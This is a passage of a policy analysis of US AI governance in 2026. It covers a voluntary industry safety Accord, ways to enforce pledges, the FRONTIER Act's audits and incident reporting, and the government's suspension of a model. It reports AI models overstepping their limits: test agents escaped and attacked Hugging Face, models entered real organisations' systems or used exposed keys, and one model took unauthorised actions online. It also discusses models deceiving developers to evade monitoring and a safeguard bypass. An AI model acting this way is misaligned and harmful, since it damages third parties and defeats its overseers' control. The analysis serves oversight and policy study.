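The fourth layer is an independent board committee, which receives reports from the control teams and auditors and must ensure that the company addresses their findings. Such a committee can be powerful in a company with dispersed owners. It would have less room to overrule the chief executive at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can therefore choose the directors.

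Under the Accord, the companies agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Sponsors of a bill could quote this, but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation when he signed.

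The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met with the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening.

| Layer | Date agreed on December 3 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How demanding the minimum has to be |
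| Internal team | Form it by December 31, 2026 | Its size and authority |
| External auditor | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | When the audit must end and who will see the results |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 | What follows if it finds a failure |

The word "aim" comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date requires an auditor to finish its work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet every deadline by the end of January without a completed audit.

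Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period, which ends in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk.

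The Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties. The task force has nevertheless begun to act somewhat like a regulator. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system for companies to report such incidents. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the pressure to report comes from companies' interest in staying on good terms with the government. That interest could be strong while this administration takes AI incidents seriously, and much weaker under the next one.

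### When a broken pledge breaks the law

Consumer protection law is one way to hold a company to a voluntary promise. Under the FTC's test, a company deceives consumers if it makes a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The main weakness of this approach is that a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating that order.

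A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but much easier to prove that the company had no outside auditor on January 1 after promising customers one. The December dates therefore made the Accord somewhat more enforceable. But they appeared in a White House statement, and the FTC would want to show that the company had made the promise to its own customers.

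The FTC has used this law against AI companies. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". That case concerned what a product could do, while a pledge such as the Accord concerns how a developer runs its safety work. A lack of political will is another obstacle. Duball noticed that President Trump left out the FTC when he listed agencies that would deal with AI misuse, and the commission's chairman now helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord.

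State attorneys general enforce similar deception laws and do not answer to the White House. In 2024, Texas used its law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarized patients' records for hospitals. The case concerned the company's claims about how rarely the software made serious errors. The company denied wrongdoing and settled. These claims were closer to safety claims, but they still concerned a measurable feature of a product.

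California's frontier AI law is more direct. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits materially false statements about whether they have done so. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

Securities law protects investors. To win a fraud suit over a broken safety pledge, shareholders generally have to show:

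- that a statement was false or misleading about something important to investors;
- that the company knew this or was reckless about it;
- that they relied on the statement when they traded;
- that the falsehood caused their losses.

Courts often dismiss lawsuits based on vague statements of good intentions, but lawsuits based on specific statements about safety can go forward. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

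The Securities and Exchange Commission has also brought AI cases, starting in 2024 with two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. These cases also concerned claims about what the companies' technology did. Stock offerings could make safety pledges subject to securities law, because investors who buy in a public offering can sue the company over an important misstatement in its registration documents without proving intent. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Such warnings also protect a company, since investors can't easily claim they were misled about a risk that the prospectus described. Shareholders would also have no loss to sue over if breaking a pledge made the company more profitable.

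The third route is procurement, in which an agency writes the promise into a contract. If the company does not comply, the agency can end the contract or claim damages. A contractor that knowingly hides an important violation while asking for payment may also owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. In 2022, the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements.

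President Trump has already used contracts to set conditions for AI. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to make vendors pay for removing models that broke those terms. He could require the Accord's outside audits in the same way. This would be quick, but it would cover only companies that want federal business, and a later president could drop the requirement from new contracts.

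OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows another way for a safety promise to gain legal weight. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, so it made commitments to them. One was that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt the release of a model, which is a more specific safety promise than any in the Accord. Few other AI companies depend on a state official in this way.

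Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue without relying on a company's voluntary pledge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A class action then accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law.

### When rivals agree to be careful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI developers agree on how to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, a court would probably weigh the benefits against any harm to competition, and the agreement would have a good chance of surviving. An agreement not to train larger models until 2028, the kind of limit that advocates of a slowdown most want, would be at much greater risk because it would restrict what competitors offer customers.

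Safety is not an automatic defense under the Sherman Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that the Act did not allow a defense based on the claim that competition itself was harmful.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers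 have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one.

The companies signed the Accord eleven days after the suit. The Accord promises regular meetings, which give future plaintiffs documented occasions on which rivals discussed their standards. The president's signature does not make the meetings immune from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about gasoline prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend an illegal scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

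Companies can cooperate legally without a new antitrust waiver. They can ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge a specific plan. The Defense Production Act, which supported the 2023 reporting rule, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors. Participants have a defense against antitrust claims if officials approve and supervise the agreement. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

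Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question on the subject in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Their caution is understandable, because an exemption could let the largest developers agree on expensive standards that keep out smaller ones. Guidance describes what the current regulators will tolerate, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, courts or the next administration. The subscribers could have filed their lawsuit even if the Justice Department had approved of the companies' conduct. Only a statute could reliably prevent such a lawsuit, and even a statute may not last. The antitrust protection in the cyber information-sharing law has lapsed twice.

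### The case for voluntary measures

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a voluntary agreement. The companies signed the Accord in September and are due to have auditors three months later. By contrast, Congress would first have to pass the FRONTIER Act, and the new federal official would then have 180 days just to write rules. Developers also know their own models better than any agency and can change a failing control without waiting for a new regulation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

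Supporters can also point out that the companies remain subject to ordinary law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that existing security laws would punish companies for neglecting problems. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). This is a serious gap for a catastrophe that kills many people, because no court award could undo the deaths. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they will have.

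The 2023 commitments offer some evidence of how well companies keep such promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was a little over 50 percent overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights. A low score may mean that a company did the work but did not publish it, which is especially likely for security. Even so, customers and legislators could not have known whether those companies had kept their commitments.

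The best argument for voluntary measures is that they let everyone try out a safeguard before Congress makes it law. If the Accord's auditors discover which controls work, Congress could write a better statute than it could today. But the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, so Congress may learn very little from the trial. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants them to report to a federal agency instead. The companies could agree to that now, without a statute, and it would give Congress some evidence for deciding which parts of the Accord to make compulsory.

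## Disclosure, incident reports and independent verification

The auditors that the six Accord companies are hiring will report to the companies' own boards. The FRONTIER Act would also send outside reviewers' findings to the government and make part of them public. The bill contains three duties that people debating AI "audits" often treat as one.

| Duty | Question it answers | Who owes it | Who checks |
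|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | What does the developer promise to do? | Large frontier developers | No outsider |
| Compliance audit | Is the developer doing it? | Large frontier developers | An outside auditor, who needs no license |
| Adequacy assessment | Is it enough? | Very large frontier developers | A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

Two failures from 2026 show the difference between checking compliance and judging adequacy. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to test their models' hacking skills only on systems cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that everyone involved believed were cut off, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A compliance audit might have caught that. OpenAI (2026) reports that its test environment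 had no direct internet access, but its models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. A compliance auditor would probably have found that promise kept. Someone judging adequacy would have had to ask whether ordinary isolation is enough for a model that is very good at hacking.

### The framework and the compliance audit

A large frontier developer would have a year from enactment to publish its framework, which would have to explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights and responds to incidents. The developer would choose the thresholds, but it would have to "implement" and "comply with" the framework, which is the main advance on a voluntary pledge. Failing to follow the published framework would violate a statute, and the government would not have to prove that anyone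 had been misled.

The developer could still change the promise. It would have 30 days after a material change to publish a justification, so a developer whose new model exceeded a threshold could raise the threshold, release the model and justify the change a month later. The Under Secretary's rules on minimum requirements should limit this, and the Office of Rep. Trahan says frameworks must conform to them. But the list of framework requirements in section 4 of the bill doesn't mention those rules, and the fines in that section are for violating the section itself. Unless section 4 cross-referenced the rules, a developer could argue that ignoring the minimum requirements carries no fine.

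The list also doesn't specifically cover containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer runs it. It does cover the security of the weights, but that mostly concerns keeping outsiders out. Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, said in August that the bill assumed a lot of work on containment and that he wanted explicit guidelines, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Detailed guidelines in a statute would age quickly, so Congress could instead add containment to the list of subjects that every framework has to cover, and the Under Secretary could then put the guidelines in the minimum requirements.

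For the yearly compliance audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to records, staff and systems, but can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any important departures and assesses whether the managers responsible have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

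This kind of audit can be fairly reliable because it compares conduct with a written text. But that also means it rewards vague commitments, such as a promise to "consider" outside testing, which is very easy to keep.

The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model it deploys, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company needs no such report. One of the models in the July incident at OpenAI was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. For such models, the bill relies on a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, which large developers would send to the Under Secretary every three months or on another agreed schedule. The bill does not define internal use, and its emergency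 provisions list development and internal use separately, so a developer might argue that testing a model during development does not count.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
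- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of the model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) by Daniel Parshall, founder of the Canary Institute for AI Policy. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, but the deadline for reporting to the Under Secretary remains 72 hours. The police could therefore learn of a dangerous model two days before the Commerce Department, which would have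 the power to suspend it.

The July incident at OpenAI is a good test of the definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models apparently attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, the harm was nowhere near catastrophic, and OpenAI did not mention any deception of its staff in its account. So the bill would require a report only if the incident was a "loss of control", a term it does not define.

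Parshall thinks "loss of control" covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. On a narrower reading, a developer loses control only when it cannot stop the model. OpenAI could presumably have shut its models down once it noticed what they were doing, so on that reading it had nothing to report. A company's lawyers could defend either reading in good faith. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the federal drafters left that condition out, which suggests they meant to cover more. Parshall wants Congress to write the broad reading into the definition.

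Anthropic's cases are harder. Between July and September it disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did not break through any barrier, and they carried out the kind of attack they had been asked to, but against the wrong targets. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal this, so the clause on deception would not apply either.

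Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. On July 30 it described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of one test with clearer evidence of this, the model continued its attack until they made the evidence unambiguous. If the definition of "loss of control" depended on whether the model was misaligned, Anthropic might have decided in July that it had nothing to report and in September that it did.

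A test based on outward events would be easier to apply within three days. Congress could base it on whether a frontier model gained unauthorized access to a computer system outside its developer's organization. The incidents at both companies would meet that test, whatever the models "believed". It would also suit an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions online. The model had no enclosure to escape from, so the problem was what it did with its access.

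The broader test would cover more minor events. OpenAI found a few other cases in which its models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter individual accounts on outside services. Each would need a report, although the Under Secretary could allow a short form.

Training a model not to attempt escapes can reduce them, but it can also unintentionally teach the model to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Parshall points out that either result would appear from outside as a fall in reports. The Under Secretary should therefore be slow to treat such a fall as a sign of improvement.

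### From discovery to investigation

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It could have met the bill's reporting deadline, which would have fallen around July 27, when it notified its testing partner and began contacting the affected organizations. But the earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

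The 72 hours begin only when a developer learns of an incident, and the bill does not directly require developers to look for incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs because a competitor had disclosed an incident. The review found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic found that one in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the first three. A large developer's framework must cover how it identifies incidents, so the minimum requirements could include a regular search of test records. Smaller frontier developers would have no framework, so this duty would not apply to them.

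The order of events in July is also a reason not to keep every report confidential. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, before it knew which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI publicly identified its models about five days later, and its statement prompted Anthropic's search. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to send only a confidential report to the Under Secretary. State attorneys general could have asked for the report, but other developers would not have seen it. Neither section 4 nor section 5 requires a developer to tell an organization that a model has broken into the organization's systems. The public would get anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2028.

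That is hard to reconcile with how supporters presented the bill. The press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office included a statement calling the July escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

Some confidentiality is necessary. A detailed report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and a company that expects every report to make headlines will be tempted to decide that an incident doesn't need reporting. Parshall cites aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss are usually safe from discipline. Congress could still require a confidential report within 72 hours and a public account some months later. In the meantime, the Under Secretary could warn other developers without naming the company. At the August event, Ian Reynolds, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, asked for more standardized disclosure, according to Defense One.

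The initial report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, though the Under Secretary may require more by regulation. Parshall objects that the bill provides "no investigative authority at all", with no subpoenas or demands for documents. This seems right for most frontier developers but is slightly too strong for very large ones. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an IVO to assess a very large developer and could then see the material behind the assessment.

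Parshall would like an investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by statute and which can subpoena evidence after a crash. The government tried a weaker version for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 under an executive order, produced a well-regarded investigation of a break-in at Microsoft but had no subpoena power. In January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved it while it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

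Employees may know about an incident before the government does. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does have a confidential channel for reporting incidents, which is open to any member of the public, including employees. But the Under Secretary must read reports from developers and only "may" read those from the public. The bill also has no protection for employees who are fired for making a report, although the June draft did.

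### How an IVO would assess a developer

By Parshall's count, roughly five companies would be large enough to need an adequacy assessment. Each would give its IVO unredacted access to records, staff and systems. The IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which in the bill means enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

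This standard would let a developer omit safeguards that are worth more than they cost. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. A further safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would save $25 billion in expected losses, but the developer could omit it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. In negligence cases, courts usually consider whether another precaution would have been worth its cost, which would be a better test here. The bill's standard also requires an expert on, say, biological weapons to estimate the economic value of a general-purpose model, and the developer will have a high estimate to offer.

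| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least every six months | The IVO sends an assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 days after the developer receives it | The developer tells the IVO which recommended changes it has made or intends to make |
| 7 days after that reply | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 days after the developer receives the report | The developer sends the Under Secretary the key findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

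Because the developer and the government receive the report at the same time, the developer can't bargain over the finished text before the government sees it, though it could still lobby the IVO over a draft. If new information undermines an earlier conclusion, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for instance to reproduce an IVO's findings.

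A hostile or slow administration could keep all this from starting. Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary licensed none, the duty would never begin. Even without obstruction, if Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and the first IVO got its license a year later, developers could wait until mid-2029 to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until the end of that year. By then a new president would have been in office for most of a year. The compliance audit is safer because it begins a year after enactment and its auditors need no license.

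Congress could provide that, if no IVO is licensed by a set date, government evaluators will do the adequacy assessment until one is.

### When the developer says no

Under the July text, an IVO can only make recommendations. The developer must describe what it has done or plans to do about them. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for not replying or for misrepresenting its actions, but not for replying that it plans to do nothing. The bill does not clearly require a developer to give reasons for refusing, though one that wanted the IVO's approval presumably would.

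The IVO would then sign an opinion that the developer's response was inadequate and send it to the Under Secretary. The public might not see it, because the developer has to publish only the original assessment. The Under Secretary could order another assessment. The Secretary could issue an emergency order, but only if the risk was both catastrophic and imminent. The bill provides very little between those two options, so a developer could operate for years with safeguards that its own verifier had judged inadequate, as long as no catastrophe was imminent.

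The Under Secretary's rules on IVOs must include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This more naturally refers to corrective action by IVOs, because the clause is in the part of the bill on licensing and only IVOs hold licenses. An ambitious official could still read it as power to make developers follow recommendations, but a developer would certainly argue for the narrower reading in court.

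Trahan's November outline addresses the gap with corrective orders, which would let the government require a developer to fix a problem. It also provides for government-assigned evaluators, so that the developer would not always choose who judges it.

The July approach has some merit. A developer usually knows its own systems better than an outside reviewer does, and some recommendations will be mistaken or not worth carrying out. Making an IVO's advice automatically binding would also give a private body governmental power, which raises constitutional doubts. A corrective order largely avoids the constitutional problem because a public official makes the decision. The official could hear the developer's objections first and reject a poor recommendation. The official would also be responsible for the result, even if the required change made the model less safe.

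### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed private verifiers goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail, and that companies lack the incentive to regulate themselves well. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators and requires AI companies to hire one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways to reach those outcomes, and the government can revoke the license of any that fails.

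The FRONTIER Act keeps much of Clark and Hadfield's proposal. An applicant for an IVO license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, explain how it would keep them up to date and show that it was independent of the AI industry. But Clark and Hadfield had in mind private regulators that could impose requirements on their clients, and the July bill would create a market for IVOs without most of that regulatory power.

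Critics of regulatory markets worry that companies will shop for the most lenient regulator, and they usually cite credit rating agencies. Before 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking the private regulators' results, but to do that it would need much of the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

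Results are also a poor guide to an IVO's quality when the harm is rare. An IVO with five clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, would have about a 60 percent chance of a clean record after ten years. A far better IVO, whose five clients each had a 0.1 percent chance, would have a 95 percent chance. The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge IVOs mainly by their methods and by the less serious failures that incident reports reveal.

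The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han give similar advice in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), which uses game theory to model a regulatory market. They found that rewarding private regulators only for catching unsafe behavior can discourage them from improving their methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught.

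Under the bill's version, an IVO can protect its license by recommending every precaution it can think of, and the developer can decline them all. The important recommendations may be hard to find in a very long list. Corrective orders would help, because an official would have to pick out the recommendations worth enforcing.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the July bill, the developer chooses and pays its IVO. The bill bans fees that depend on the result only in its section on compliance audits. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to regulation, and the Under Secretary would presumably extend the ban to them. Even then, a developer could hire a different IVO next time. An IVO with only five possible clients would lose a fifth of its market if one left, so it would have more to fear from an unhappy client than a large accounting firm does. The bill would also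 shield IVOs from most lawsuits, which would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be strict.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half of the plants went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. For the rest, the experiment changed four things:

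- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Independent technicians measured the same plants and found that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

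The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The comparison with AI is also loose, because a second technician can repeat a smokestack measurement, while two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is good enough. Still, the July bill contains only one of the four elements, the Under Secretary's power to have findings reproduced. Government assignment, as in Trahan's outline, would add a second. Fixed fees from a common fund would be a simple further step, since large developers would already pay the government a registration fee.

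If the government assigns evaluators to developers, an official can pick a friendly one for a political ally and a hostile one for a company that has annoyed the White House. Drawing names at random from a list of licensed IVOs would reduce this risk, although the IVO chosen would still need the right expertise and no conflict of interest involving the developer.

In 2000, the year before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Under the Act, companies still choose and pay their auditors.

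Research on the board is mostly encouraging. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that the more than 600 small audit firms that left the market after the reform were, on average, worse than those that stayed. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Both studies are observational, and plenty of bad auditing remains. The board's staff found significant deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though they choose many audits for review because those audits look risky.

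Inspection can improve auditing even when the client pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have a similar job, with far fewer firms to watch and standards that are much less settled. But an overseer created by statute can still be abolished. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have eliminated the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the provision did not survive in the Senate.

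### Outside assessors in 2026

Some developers already allow outside reviews that no statute requires. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to assess its models' behavior and publish their findings. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information with it. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

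Both companies have since made longer-term arrangements. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

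Anthropic compared its METR visitors to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. The day-to-day work may be similar, but bank examiners are there under a statute, and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI could decline to renew their arrangements after a critical report. Their reputations would suffer, which may be enough to deter them while the public is watching.

METR has already shown that it will publish criticism. On October 20 it published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report where the company claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling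 out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader of the redacted report would have formed too favorable a view. This is a good argument for giving the government unredacted assessments, as the FRONTIER Act would. The review also shows how a favorable assessment could become outdated. An IVO that reached METR's conclusion might well have found the risk acceptable under the bill's standard, but a more capable model could invalidate that finding even if the safeguards stayed the same. Once the IVO concluded that the risk was no longer acceptable, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary.

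## Approval before release and the power to stop a model

What officials could do about an IVO's warning would depend on the powers Congress had given them. Arguments about "licensing" AI usually involve four different powers:

- registration: the developer tells the government who it is, and the government cannot refuse;
- mandatory testing: the developer must let the government test a model before release, but may release it whatever the results;
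- licensing: the developer may not release a model until the government approves it;
- a stop order: the developer needs no permission, but the government can order it to suspend or restrict a model it has built or released.

Licensing and stop orders can both keep a dangerous model away from the public. They differ most when officials do nothing, because a model that needs a license stays off the market, while a model that officials only have the power to stop remains available.

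The FRONTIER Act includes a registration requirement and a stop power. Under the July U.S. House text, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and unlike a licensing authority, the Under Secretary would have no power to reject one because the model is unsafe. Registration would mostly help officials know whom to serve with an order. Smaller frontier developers would not have to register, although the stop power would apply to them too. Parshall, in *Congress moves at tech pace*, wants the registry to include them.

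### The shutdown of Fable 5

The government has already stopped a released model without any of these bills. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12 it received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

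The letter did not explain the security concern. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Neither side is neutral, and the letter contained no findings an outsider could check.

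Commerce allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government more access to future models before release. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute requires an AI model to have such approval.

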